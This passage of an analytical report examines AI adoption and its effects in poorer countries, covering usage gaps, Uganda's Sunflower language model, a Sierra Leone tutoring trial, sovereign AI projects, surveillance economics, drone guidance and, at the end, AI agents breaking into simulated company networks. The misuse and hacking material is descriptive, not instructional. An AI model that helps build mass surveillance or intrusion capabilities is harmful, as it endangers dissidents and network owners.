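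| **Have electricity** | 98.1% | 88.9% | 1.10 times |
| **Use the internet, among people with electricity** | 91.8% | 73.9% | 1.24 times |
| **Have basic digital skills, among internet users** | 77.8% | 73.4% | 1.06 times |
| **Use AI, among people with those skills** | 39.2% | 32.0% | 1.23 times |

The four advantages multiply to give the ratio of 1.79 for early 2026. On a logarithmic scale, where their contributions can be added, electricity and the internet account for 54% of the gap and skills for 10%. The remaining 35% covers everything else, including price, language, payment and whether AI is useful in people's work. Even if price explained all of that remainder, removing its effect would leave the North with 1.45 times the South's rate of use.

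The calculation has weaknesses. People without internet access are poorer on average than people with it, so connecting them would not make them use AI as much as their neighbours do. Some are offline because they can't afford a phone or data, and cheaper tokens would not solve that price problem. The calculation is also somewhat circular, because Microsoft's estimate of AI use depends partly on how many people have computers and so was bound to be low where few people do.

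Misra and colleagues make the stronger claim that the main obstacle is internet access rather than a lack of demand. In the 15 least connected economies for which they have national estimates, an average of 23% of people online use AI, compared with 20% in the other countries. In Zambia the share is 34%. But the first people to get online in a poor country tend to be urban, educated and better off, and those who follow may be less interested in AI. Microsoft's own totals for the two blocs also count against the claim, since about 31% of people online use AI in the North and 23% in the South.

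Dividing by a small number of internet users can also produce nonsensical results. In the same table, 55% of Burundi's internet users appear to use AI, a higher share than in France, because the calculation divides an East African average by Burundi's very low rate of internet access. Misra and colleagues sensibly left Burundi out of their 15 countries. Zambia's 34% comes from a national estimate, but the method is equally sensitive to errors there.

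A phone is enough to ask an AI about a sick goat, but not to write software or work through a ministry's accounts. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* recommends "small AI", its term for low-cost tools that work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones. These tools would get around the shortage of computers for simple tasks, but would help less with the kind of work in which rich countries use AI most heavily.

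**Language.** South Korea gives the clearest sign that language matters. On the country's university entrance exam, a model once used in the free version of ChatGPT scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. Over roughly the same period, the share of Koreans using AI rose from 25.9% in early 2025 to 37.1% a year later. Koreans already had money, electricity and fast internet, so none of those can explain the rise. Government programmes and a craze for AI pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli probably explain part of it.

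The evidence for smaller languages is weaker. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* states that Malawi and Laos use less AI than their income and internet access would predict, and links this to their languages. But Malawi's figure is a regional average, identical to those of Angola, Madagascar and Mozambique, so it can't be used to isolate the effect of Chichewa. Comparing the Philippines with Indonesia gives slightly better evidence. The Philippines is poorer but uses much more English, and 20% of its internet users use AI, compared with 16% in Indonesia. However, other differences between the two countries could explain the gap.

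**Skills and institutions.** The skills in the table are basic ones, such as finding information online. Recognising when a chatbot is wrong about a medicine takes more advanced skills. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also lists weak management, data and institutions as obstacles. New America's *Closing the Adoption Gap* (2026) likewise examines factors other than technical capability that promote or inhibit AI use in the Global South. These factors are hard to measure across countries. They matter more to a ministry than to someone using a chatbot on a phone, since a ministry cannot connect a model to patient records kept on paper.

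Price becomes a serious barrier for anyone who wants more than a free chatbot. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, which is 0.3% of GDP per person in Norway, 12% in Kenya and 40% in Malawi. Customers usually also need a card that works for foreign purchases, which many people in poor countries don't have. Companies could charge less in poorer countries and accept mobile money, both of which would probably help more than another fall in the cost of tokens.

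At Kimi K2.6's prices, an assistant for nurses in the clinics from the earlier examples costs the health ministry about 46 cents per clinic per day. A tenfold price cut would reduce that to about 5 cents, but clinics without electricity would still be unable to run it.

### Earlier technologies

Some technologies have reached poor countries without becoming widely used. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied 25 technologies, including steamships, railways, electricity, tractors, telephones and personal computers, in more than 100 countries over the past two centuries. They examined how long each technology took to reach a country and how much people used it once it arrived.

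Records of a technology's first years are often missing, so Comin and Mestieri worked out the arrival date from the shape of the curve that followed. Use grows quickly at first and then more slowly. In simplified form, after adjusting for the size of the economy, their equation is

ln(use) = a + b · t + k · ln(t − T)

t is the current year, T is the year the technology arrived in the country, and a measures how intensively the country uses it. The constants b and k describe the technology and are the same in every country. A later arrival shifts the curve to the right, and a lower intensity shifts it down.

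Late adoption and lower intensity of use look alike early on, but the effect of late adoption fades with time. With k = 1, suppose a country gets a technology ten years after the leader. When the follower has had it for 5 years and the leader for 15, the leader uses three times as much. After 50 and 60 years, the leader uses only 1.2 times as much. If the follower's intensity is half the leader's, it will still be half after a century.

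Comin and Mestieri found that newer technologies reached countries much sooner after their invention. Steam and motor ships took more than a century on average to arrive, while personal computers took less than two decades. But the gap between Western countries and the rest in how intensively they used a technology was wider for newer technologies than for older ones. In their model of economic growth, which included both trends, slow arrival explained much of the divergence in incomes in the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use explained the divergence in the twentieth.

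AI fits the first half of this pattern. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by early 2025 Microsoft found users in all 147 economies it tracks. Whether AI fits the second half is less certain. In Comin and Mestieri's basic model, a country's use rises in proportion to its income, so a poor country counts as having low intensity of use only if it uses less than its income would predict. Anthropic's figure of 0.7 is mildly encouraging by that standard, because it means that from richer to poorer countries, Claude use falls proportionally less than income.

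Their results depend on the assumption that a technology spreads along the same kind of curve everywhere. If poor countries adopt it in bursts, for instance when a new government builds a power grid, a late start may show up in the equation as low intensity. The general finding also has exceptions, and the largest is recent.

### The mobile phone

Mobile phones spread through poor countries faster than almost anyone expected. The table uses rounded figures from the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that collects telephone statistics.

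| Subscriptions per 100 people | Developed countries | Developing countries | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2001** | 47 | 8 | 39 | 5.9 |
| **2005** | 82 | 23 | 59 | 3.6 |
| **2010** | 113 | 69 | 44 | 1.6 |
| **2015** | 125 | 93 | 32 | 1.3 |

Between 2001 and 2005 the gap in phone subscriptions grew by 20 per 100 people, even though developing countries were catching up quickly. A widening gap in points is normal when a technology is young, so the growth from 9.8 to 12.6 points in Microsoft's data is not alarming by itself. The flat ratio is more worrying, because the ratio for phones fell by more than a third in the first four years of the table. The ratio for AI has not fallen, although Microsoft's series covers little more than a year and starts from a much smaller ratio.

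Cheap handsets helped phones spread, but the industry also had to get around most of the barriers that now hold back AI. Prepaid cards let people buy a few minutes at a time with cash, without a bank account or a monthly contract. Callers could speak any language and did not have to read. Telephone companies built their own masts and ran many of them on diesel, because they could earn the money back from calls. A household without electricity could pay to charge its phone in the market.

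AI services can use the networks and payment systems built for mobile phones. A farmer who already has a phone and mobile money could ask a model a question by voice and pay a few cents for the answer. But AI differs from phone service in two important ways. Advice on planting maize is useful only if it is right for the district, while a phone call is useful as soon as the other person has a phone. Phone companies also had a strong reason to build masts in places with no service, because callers there would pay. An AI company earns very little from users of a free chatbot, so it has less reason to bring them electricity or a signal.

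Subscription counts also make phone use look more equal than it is, because many people have several SIM cards and a subscription used for two calls a week counts the same as one used to stream video all day. Part of the old gap in ownership has become a gap in data use and phone quality.

### What to look for in the AI data

The South may be following the North's path a few years late, or its use may level off permanently below the North's. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. On the simplest such curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows by a fixed percentage each year, so if the South were only late, its ratio would grow as fast as the North's. From the first half of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, the ratio grew by 28% in the South and 36% in the North. This is slight evidence that the South's use will level off lower, but a small error in Microsoft's estimates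 could reverse the result.

AI adoption would be following the pattern of mobile phones if the North-to-South usage ratio of 1.78 began to fall while use was still growing in the North. The ratio should fall for countries such as Kenya and Cambodia as well as for India. A narrower gap in percentage points would be weaker evidence, because that gap will narrow anyway once nearly everyone in the North who wants AI is using it.

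AI would be repeating Comin and Mestieri's pattern if the number of users evened out across countries but the amount of use per person, adjusted for income, did not. Signs of this would be Anthropic's 0.7 figure rising above 1 or a growing gap in tokens per worker, though nobody yet publishes tokens per worker by country. In Microsoft's data, a nurse who asks a free chatbot one question a month and a Meta engineer who uses millions of tokens a day each count as one AI user.

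## What governments and civil groups gain

The best-measured gain from AI in a low-resource state so far comes from Sierra Leone, where pupils who used Google's Gemini as a mathematics tutor for eight weeks learned noticeably more than those in ordinary lessons. In Uganda, a small non-profit has built a translation model that outperforms larger systems in most of the country's languages. Evidence from clinics and activist groups is much thinner. Low AI prices also help governments that want to read their citizens' messages.

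### Uganda's Sunflower model

Ugandans speak about 40 languages, and commercial developers have little reason to support most of them. According to the China Media Project, the head of the non-profit Sunbird AI said at the October 2025 launch of its Sunflower model that big technology companies would not cover these languages because there was no money in them.

*Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built the model from two versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3, with 14 billion and 32 billion weights, by training them further on text in Ugandan languages. Much of this text was not online, so the team scanned out-of-print books and transcribed radio programmes. They also matched Bible translations in 28 languages verse by verse, although some of these used archaic forms. They then trained the models to follow instructions and to prefer the better of two answers.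 One pair of answers taught the models that the king of Buganda is called the Kabaka, not the Mwami. Others discouraged them from repeating the same word endlessly.

The larger Sunflower model translated more accurately than the alternatives in 24 of the 31 Ugandan languages tested. When someone asked in Acholi how to apply for a passport, the smaller one explained the procedure, while ChatGPT treated the question as one about a distance in kilometres. Akera and colleagues credit part of this success to working in one region. Related languages share structures and vocabulary, so text in one language helps the model with another, and a local team can quickly spot bad answers.

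Sunflower is cheap to run. At four bits per weight, the smaller model takes up about 8 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-14B-GGUF* offers compressed versions that run without a GPU but are somewhat less accurate.

For newer work, Sunbird used Google's open-weight Gemma. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, attributes this choice partly to Gemma's small models, which cost about as much to train as Qwen 3 but need less computation to run and fit on phones. Developers can also train them on speech, which matters where many people can't read. Munga concludes that African developers choose Chinese models for practical reasons and would switch if American companies offered something better.

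Sunbird AI still uses Qwen, and has released a version of Sunflower based on the newer Qwen 3.5. It can switch between foreign models fairly easily because it can train whichever one suits it on its own collection of Ugandan text and recordings.

Results are still uneven, as the Gemma version shows. Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B*, a preview release, covers 69 African languages. The translation scores below, which run from 0 to 1, measure how many short runs of characters the model's translation shares with a human one. The last column gives errors per 100 words when the model transcribes speech.

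| Language | From English | Into English | Transcription errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Swahili** | 0.61 | 0.63 | 16 |
| **Nyanja (Chichewa)** | 0.63 | 0.55 | 59 |
| **Luganda** | 0.51 | 0.44 | 50 |
| **Acholi** | 0.42 | 0.29 | 41 |
| **Bemba** | 0.33 | 0.31 | 57 |
| **Rukonjo** | 0.31 | 0.24 | 73 |

For the Zambian clinics in the earlier examples, this model might produce a usable first draft of a leaflet in Nyanja but probably not in Bemba. Its Bemba transcripts are better than the last column suggests, because Bemba words are long and a single wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error. Only 14% of the letters were wrong. A wrong letter in the name of a medicine could still matter. Sunbird advises users to have a speaker check the output in the weaker languages.

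It is harder to say how many people Sunflower has helped. At the launch, Uganda's Ministry of ICT and National Guidance predicted in *Uganda launches an Artificial Intelligence (AI) language model* that farmers would get weather updates in their own languages and that mothers could ask health questions in Runyankole. Recent download counts were 869 for the 14-billion-weight model and 36 for the larger, more accurate one. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since a single copy could serve thousands of people through an app, but these counts don't suggest wide adoption by other organisations.

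### The Sierra Leone tutoring trial

Sierra Leone abolished school fees in 2018, and enrolment rose much faster than the supply of qualified teachers. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI tutor in 12 government-supported secondary schools in the Port Loko district. The trial involved 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older in 48 mathematics classes. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half the classes to use Gemini and the other half to continue with ordinary lessons.

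All the teachers received the same one-day training. In the Gemini classes, they were to use the tutor in two of the four weekly mathematics periods for eight weeks, or 12 hours. The teacher introduced the topic, and the pupils then worked through it with Gemini in pairs, one typing and the other taking notes. Afterwards the class discussed what it had learned. Gemini ran in a mode that guides pupils with questions, and it gave a direct solution in 2% of its messages.

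After adjusting for starting scores, pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the others at the end. That would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Without the adjustment, the difference was 0.22 and the interval included zero, partly because the Gemini classes started slightly behind.

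Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, describes the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. The conversion implies that a typical year of schooling in low- and middle-income countries adds only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, so even a modest improvement counts as more than a year.

Stronger pupils gained the most. The fitted results imply a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average, 0.25 for an average pupil and 0.06 for a pupil who started one standard deviation below average. All of the gain came from grade 8, where it was about 0.35 standard deviations. In grade 7, the Gemini classes did slightly worse than the others. There were only 16 grade 7 classes, so this result needs to be replicated, but a ministry should not assume that the tutor will work equally well for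 every age group.

Google.org and the Gates Foundation funded the trial, and Google, which makes Gemini, helped to run it. The result is more credible because the researchers registered their plan in advance and a separate company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. However, the comparison classes had no devices and followed a different lesson format, so the trial measured the effect of a whole package, including tablets, work in pairs and novelty. A third group using ordinary educational software on the same tablets would have shown how much Gemini itself contributed.

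The published results do not include a cost per pupil, so the table gives a rough estimate. Pupils and Gemini exchanged 113,344 messages, about half of them from Gemini. The table assumes that each Gemini reply used 2,000 input tokens and 1,200 output tokens, including reasoning, at Kimi K3's list price. It also uses assumed wages and tablet prices, and divides the total among the 871 pupils in the Gemini classes.

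| Item | Assumption | Cost per pupil |
|---|---|---|
| **Model use** | About 56,700 replies | $1.60 |
| **On-site monitors** | 12 people for nine weeks at $50 a week | $6.20 |
| **Tablets** | 18 per school at $150 each | $37 |

If schools used the tablets for three years with three groups of pupils a year, their cost would fall to about $4 per pupil. Even then, the tablets and monitors would cost over six times as much as the tokens, not counting internet access, electricity and teacher training. A tenfold fall in the price of tokens would save only about $1.40 per pupil.

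It would be hard to run a national programme without the monitors. EducAid, a charity that runs schools in Sierra Leone, placed a monitor in each school to charge the tablets and fix technical problems. In focus groups after the trial, nine teachers complained about unreliable internet or power, and one said the connection normally stayed down until the monitor intervened. Without this support, each class might use the tablets for much less than 12 hours.

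Other projects have focused more on cost. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Bets* reports that a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp in Ghana produced a year's learning gains in eight months for $5 per student. WhatsApp runs on phones that many families already own, which may explain most of the saving. EdTech Hub describes an earlier trial in 24 schools in Sierra Leone that compared the cost-effectiveness of individual tablets, shared tablets and a projector for the whole class. Adding an AI tutor to a similar trial would show the education ministry whether to spend its next dollar on a better model or more tablets.

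### Evidence from clinics

Health ministries have much less evidence to go on. The World Bank reports that an Indian app that listens to coughs for signs of tuberculosis has screened more than 120,000 patients and increased correct diagnoses by up to 16%. "Up to" suggests that 16% was the best result, not the average, and the benefit depends on what the app replaced. The app may have done much better than a rushed health worker asking about symptoms and still not be as good as a laboratory test.

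An invented example shows why such an app could still be valuable. Suppose 1% of 120,000 people have tuberculosis, and the app catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the healthy. It would flag 12,960 people, of whom 1,080 are ill. If a laboratory test costs $10, confirming these cases would cost about $130,000, or $120 for each case found. Testing everyone would cost $1.2 million, or $1,000 per case. The app would save over $1 million but miss 120 people with a dangerous, infectious disease. To decide whether that was acceptable, a health ministry would need the app's real error rates from its own clinics.

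In Nigeria, where there are 9,000 patients per doctor according to the World Bank, a start-up has built a tool that turns doctors' speech into structured clinical notes. It runs on a small computer in the ward, so it keeps working when the internet fails. The tool is meant to give doctors more time with patients. The obvious test would measure how many more patients doctors see and how often the notes contain errors.

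### National programmes and foreign partners

Many governments want "sovereign AI", which usually means the ability to develop, run and govern AI with a country's own infrastructure, data and staff. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks sovereign AI projects in its Sovereign AI Index. To qualify, a project must have government backing, an explicit link to national strategic interests and substantial public investment in domestic computing, models or data. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 such projects in 67 countries as of mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. The ten countries that joined in the first half of 2026, including Cambodia, Ghana, Nepal and Papua New Guinea, are all lower- or middle-income economies.

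India has 11 projects, more than any other country. It added four computing programmes in the first half of 2026, including one of its largest AI clusters, and presented two models, Sarvam and Param2, at a summit in Delhi in February. It is also one of the few places with working programmes in computing, models and data. None of this shows how many officials or citizens use the results. India is also a poor guide to most low-resource states because it can spread the cost of a model over more than a billion people. Forty per cent of the countries in the index have only one project.

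The money is much more concentrated than the projects. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* attributes about 90% of disclosed investment to ten countries, and nearly two thirds to the United Arab Emirates and Japan. The University of Cape Town, by contrast, has a grant of about $4.2 million for a computing centre that African researchers will share. That would buy about eight of the B300 servers needed to run Kimi K3. The university aims to have 300 users at five or more institutions by the third year, which is about $14,000 of the grant per user.

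Most of these projects still depend on foreign companies. More than three fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four fifths of those involve an American one. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. Of the 25 model projects that disclose which existing model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama. Projects in five countries, including Uganda and Egypt, use Alibaba's Qwen.

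Projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% of the total between April and August, and they make up about half of those added since January. This may reflect growing independence, but some of the newer projects may not have chosen their suppliers yet, and some governments may prefer not to name theirs.

The number of foreign partners in a project roughly indicates how much power foreigners have over it. A government keeps the weights and chips it already has, but a foreign company that operates its data centre could stop the service within a day.

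More countries are training models from scratch, partly because they fear being cut off. CNAS counts 21 such projects, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. South Korea's A.X K1, which has 519 billion weights, took 73 days to train on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips. That is 1.8 to 2.7 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $4.5 million to $6.7 million at an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour. Salaries, data and failed experiments would add a lot to the total.

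These models are all far behind the frontier, but a weak model can still do a particular job well. Officials in the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, which Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents. It now does this better than one of Meta's Llama models. Switzerland is rich, but Ticino's approach of choosing one task and training a model for it is much like Sunbird's.

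Governments seem to be putting their money in the wrong place. Four fifths of the new projects in the first half of 2026 involved infrastructure, while only 5% collected or shared data. Yet Sunbird owes much of its success to its collection of Ugandan text, which is useful with any base model and won't be obsolete in four years. In *Sovereign AI*, Vota (2026) offers one explanation, which is that the loudest advocate of sovereign AI is Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells the chips. It is also easier for a minister to publicize a new data centre than a collection of sentences in Lugbara.

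### Whether indebted governments should build AI

The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* argues that many governments can't afford to subsidise AI production. Their public debt is already high, and they often fail to measure the full cost of industrial policies. The paper recommends that they adopt existing AI instead, by improving governance and making it easier for businesses to use it.

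Borrowing costs strengthen this argument. In the earlier example, a government with 10,000 officials saved $281,000 a year by buying four servers for $2.12 million instead of paying for hosted access to Kimi K3. If it borrowed that $2.12 million at 10%, first-year interest would be $212,000, about three quarters of the saving. The same money could instead pay for teachers or vaccines, whose benefits are much better established. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* adds that many national AI projects lack clear funding and technical expertise, so a government may borrow to buy servers it doesn't have the staff to run.

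The best argument for domestic servers is that a country that only buys access to AI can lose it. Lawfare (2026) describes many sovereign AI projects as a hedge against Washington changing its rules, restricting access or using other countries' dependence as leverage. This fear became reasonable in June 2026, when the US government forced the withdrawal of two Anthropic models. Domestic servers insure against that risk, so costing more than hosted access is not a sufficient reason to reject them.

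But the need for insurance doesn't justify a large programme, because stored weights and a few servers for essential services cost far less than an AI industry. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes "managed interdependence", a middle way between independence and dependence. Vota (2026), in *Twenty Finance Ministers Have Leverage. One Does Not*, suggests that governments negotiate jointly with the large cloud companies, since a single small country has no bargaining power. A joint contract could require several months' notice before a provider withdraws a model, giving each government time to switch to its own servers. The contract would offer little protection if the provider's own government ordered the withdrawal.

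Sunflower shows another weakness in the case for adoption alone. A nurse who speaks Acholi can't use a model that doesn't understand it, and no company expects to earn enough from Acholi speakers to build one, so someone else has to pay for the data. An indebted government has more reason to subsidise this data than any other part of AI production, because it is relatively cheap and every later model can use it. The Center for Global Development's argument is much stronger against data centres and national chatbots that duplicate what the country could download for free.

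### Why activists and newsrooms want local models

Civil groups have their own reasons to run models locally, which Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, explains in the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*. If an activist uses ChatGPT or Claude to plan a protest, the provider can read what she writes, a dishonest employee could steal it, and a government can ask the provider to hand it over. Paying for a closed model also usually takes a credit card, which many people under authoritarian rule don't have. An open-weight model on her own laptop avoids all these problems.

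The same reasoning applies to a newspaper with a confidential source or a charity with a list of women in its shelters. A newsroom could use Sunbird's Gemma model to transcribe a Swahili interview, in clips of up to 30 seconds, without sending the recording to anyone. *Openness in AI development* (Giandana Gigena, 2026), written for the digital-rights group Access Now, argues more broadly that openness gives people more control over AI and a path to long-term independence.

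Running an open-weight model locally protects a dissident from the provider and from anyone who can put pressure on it, which matters where the government has influence over technology companies. Police can still seize her laptop or infect it with spyware, and running the model locally does not protect the messages she sends afterwards. For less sensitive work, she could instead remove names and places and use a hosted model. Gladstein therefore goes too far in calling open weights the only way for a dissident to use AI without leaking information.

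The documented uses are encouraging but mostly anecdotal. Gladstein writes that the Human Rights Foundation has equipped dozens of prominent activists with AI assistants in the past year. Activists have used AI to build online museums about political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for communicating when the internet is down. These groups rarely have money for programmers, so this software might not have existed otherwise. But Gladstein is an advocate describing his own organisation's work, and he doesn't say how many people use these tools or which ones the activists built with local models.

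Gladstein also concedes that local AI is at an early stage and that models small enough for a phone can't yet run the assistants activists need. A good laptop can do more, but the strongest open-weight models need a server that costs over half a million dollars. An activist therefore has to choose between a weaker model that keeps her data private and a stronger one that runs on someone else's computer.

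Simpler local tools are further along. Google DeepMind's *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap* describes a Swahili model that Crane AI Labs built for areas with poor coverage. The model is small enough to run on a phone without an internet connection, so a charity's field workers could use it to draft messages in a village with no signal. Sunflower is probably still the best-documented achievement by a civil group, since Sunbird is a non-profit and published its test results.

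### Cheaper surveillance

Governments have long been able to collect far more messages than their staff could read. Suppose 10 million people each send 20 messages a day, averaging 50 tokens each. If a person takes five seconds to read a message, reading them all takes about 35,000 people working eight hours a day. At $10 a day each, their wages would total $350,000 a day. A model priced at $0.20 per million input tokens, the same as OpenAI's cheapest GPT-5.6 model, could read the same 10 billion tokens for $2,000.

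A government could avoid OpenAI's notice by using an open-weight model. At the speeds measured for Kimi K3, three servers running day and night could handle the load. A smaller model that only sorts messages by topic would need much less hardware.

The model would make many mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the messages, officials would need about 350 people to check 2 million false alarms a day. But a repressive government may not care much about accuracy, so an old or mediocre model is good enough for surveillance sooner than it is for medicine. A health ministry fails at its own task when a clinic's model makes an error, but if the secret police question the wrong person, most of the harm falls on that person, and the fear this spreads may even suit the government.

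In at least one case, people have tried to build and sell such a system. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned a group of accounts, probably based in China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help debug and promote a surveillance tool. According to their sales material, the tool would search social media for posts about protests related to China and send reports to the Chinese authorities. It appeared to run on a version of Meta's open-weight Llama. OpenAI could not verify the sales claims, so it is not known whether the tool worked.

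OpenAI found out only because the developers had used ChatGPT for part of the work. If they had used an open-weight model for the debugging too, OpenAI would have seen nothing. China is also far from a low-resource state, so the case is little evidence of how many poorer governments have tried the same thing. Those governments could buy a finished product from a foreign company without needing their own engineers.

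Governments that already control the networks or can read what people post in public gain most from cheap inference, because it doesn't give a government access to messages it couldn't already collect. End-to-end encryption still hides the content of a message from the telephone company, although the government may be able to see who sent it to whom.

On balance, the evidence suggests that cheap inference helps repressive governments more than their opponents. Surveillance is high-volume work, so it benefits most directly from a low price per token. Governments also have access to people's messages, the servers to process them and the power to act on what they find. Activists gain mainly on a few important tasks, such as building an app or investigating an official, and they still risk arrest for this work. This judgement rests more on economics than on measurement, because governments don't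 publish the results of their surveillance and activists have good reason to hide their methods.

Speakers of small languages have had some protection from surveillance because models processed those languages poorly. Work like Sunbird's will gradually remove that protection. A model that can transcribe a farmer's question in Acholi can also transcribe a tapped phone call, and Sunbird's licence lets anyone download the Gemma version.

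## What small militaries and armed groups can field

In Ukraine, a module that steers a drone through the last few hundred metres to its target costs about $70. In December 2026, Britain's AISI reported that a closed model had broken into a well-protected simulated company network at a median cost of $168. A small army or rebel group can afford either sum, but it will often get worse results than Ukraine or a testing laboratory, because AI is a small part of the cost of a working military capability.

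### Guided drones

Most attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. Russian jammers often cut the link between pilot and drone near the target. If the drone has a guidance module, the pilot selects an object on the screen while the link still works, and a small computer on the drone then tracks the object and steers towards it. A module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres, according to RBC-Ukraine.

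The models that do this are much smaller and more specialised than Kimi K3. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* reports that much of Ukraine's visual AI relies on free software such as YOLOv8. The smallest version of YOLOv8 has about 3 million weights, and K3 has nearly 900,000 times as many. YOLOv8 takes in a picture and returns the position and type of each object it recognises, but it can't translate a sentence or plan an operation. A frontier language model would not fit on the drone, and running one in a data centre would require the link that the jammers cut. It would also have to respond quickly, since a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 450 metres in 16 seconds.

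Cheap chips, cheap cameras and free vision software made Ukraine's drones affordable. The falling price of tokens had almost nothing to do with it, so the drones are not evidence that cheap language models, which are a different technology, help small armies.

The Fourth Law's $70 module adds little to the price of a drone. A Vyriy-10 drone with the module costs 18,500 hryvnias (about $450), according to Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones*. A night version of another model, with a thermal camera, costs 48,000 hryvnias (about $1,100), according to razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*. Western modules cost more. Militarnyi's *Ukraine to Receive 33,000 AI-Based Guidance Modules for Drones* describes a Pentagon contract with the US-German company Auterion. Press reports in 2025 valued the contract at about $50 million, or roughly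 $1,500 per module.

Deliveries have grown quickly. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. In July 2026, Auterion and the Ukrainian manufacturer Skyfall began delivering 50,000 guided drones with German funding, according to *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026).

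CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, so that a crew needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The Fourth Law's chief executive makes a more modest general claim, that the module makes strikes two to four times as effective (Hubina (2025), in *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones*). The effect on costs follows from a simple formula:

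cost per hit = price of a drone / share of drones that hit

The guidance module raises the drone's price from about $380 to $450. If 15% of unguided drones hit, each hit costs about $2,500. If guidance raises the hit rate to 75%, each hit costs $600. If it only doubles the hit rate to 30%, each hit costs $1,500, which is still a good return on the extra $70.

These hit rates come from manufacturers, soldiers and officials, who all have some interest in the technology succeeding. The units that got modules first may also have had the best pilots, and pilots may save guided drones for easy targets. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, told the Kyiv Independent that she suspects marketing drives much of the talk about AI drones. An army could measure the modules' effect by giving them to a randomly chosen half of its crews and comparing hits per launch between the two groups.

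A person still chooses the target, and the machine controls only the final approach, as DroneXL (2026) wrote of a new Ukrainian model in July. This is partly because the vision models, according to Bondar, can tell a tank from a person but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian.

Ukraine is also a poor guide to what a small force can do, because it has close to a million people in uniform, a large drone industry and rich donors. The best-known case from a smaller force is Libya. In 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had attacked retreating convoys in 2020 with weapons that included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone with image recognition. The panel wrote that the weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer, STM, replied that the Kargu-2 can't attack unless an operator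 gives the order. The panel did not report how many of the drones hit anything, so the case shows that a small force can obtain such weapons but provides little evidence of how well they work.

### Language models on closed networks

Language models do suit other army work, such as translating intercepted messages, searching captured documents, summarising reports and drafting orders. Armies prefer to do this work on networks with no internet connection, so that neither an enemy nor a foreign developer can read the material. Open-weight models can run on these networks.

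Ukraine uses a text-analysis tool called Griselda to extract intelligence from group chats and intercepted Russian communications. CSIS reports that AI replaces 99% of human labour in this kind of sound and text analysis. That figure probably covers only the initial sorting, since someone still has to decide whether an intercepted order is genuine.

In March 2025, the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence branch, had been building a language model trained on about 100 billion words of Arabic, much of it from intercepted conversations. They could not establish whether the unit had used it. Few armies could copy the project, because Israel, despite its small population, has one of the world's best-funded intelligence services and reservists who work at leading AI companies.

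Most small militaries and armed groups could use existing open-weight models, which can already translate the major languages. Suppose a small army records 500 hours of radio speech a day. At 120 words a minute, that is 3.6 million words, or 4.8 million tokens. If a translator needs four hours for each hour of speech, the army would need 250 translators. Translating the transcripts at Kimi K2.6's prices would cost about $24 a day. To keep the transcripts off the internet, the army could translate them on the $30,000 machine with two older accelerators from the earlier example, which could handle several times as much if it ran day and night.

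The transcript is the weak point. Judging by the error rates of Sunbird's preview model, speech recognition is still poor in many smaller languages, and battlefield radio is often noisy and full of slang and code words. A wrong place name could send soldiers to the wrong village. Before relying on such a system, an army should test it on old intercepts whose meaning it has since confirmed, and count the errors that would have changed a decision.

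Documented uses by the armies of poor countries are very hard to find. Either secrecy or a lack of use may explain this, since a model on a closed network leaves no trace outside it.

### Hacking by AI agents

AI agents have improved faster at breaking into computer networks than at almost any other military task. The results below come from cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks.

| Simulated network | Model | Result | Cost or limit per attempt |
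|---|---|---|---|
| **Enterprise attack**, reported March 2026 | Best public model of early 2026 | More than half the steps, but no full run | About £65 |
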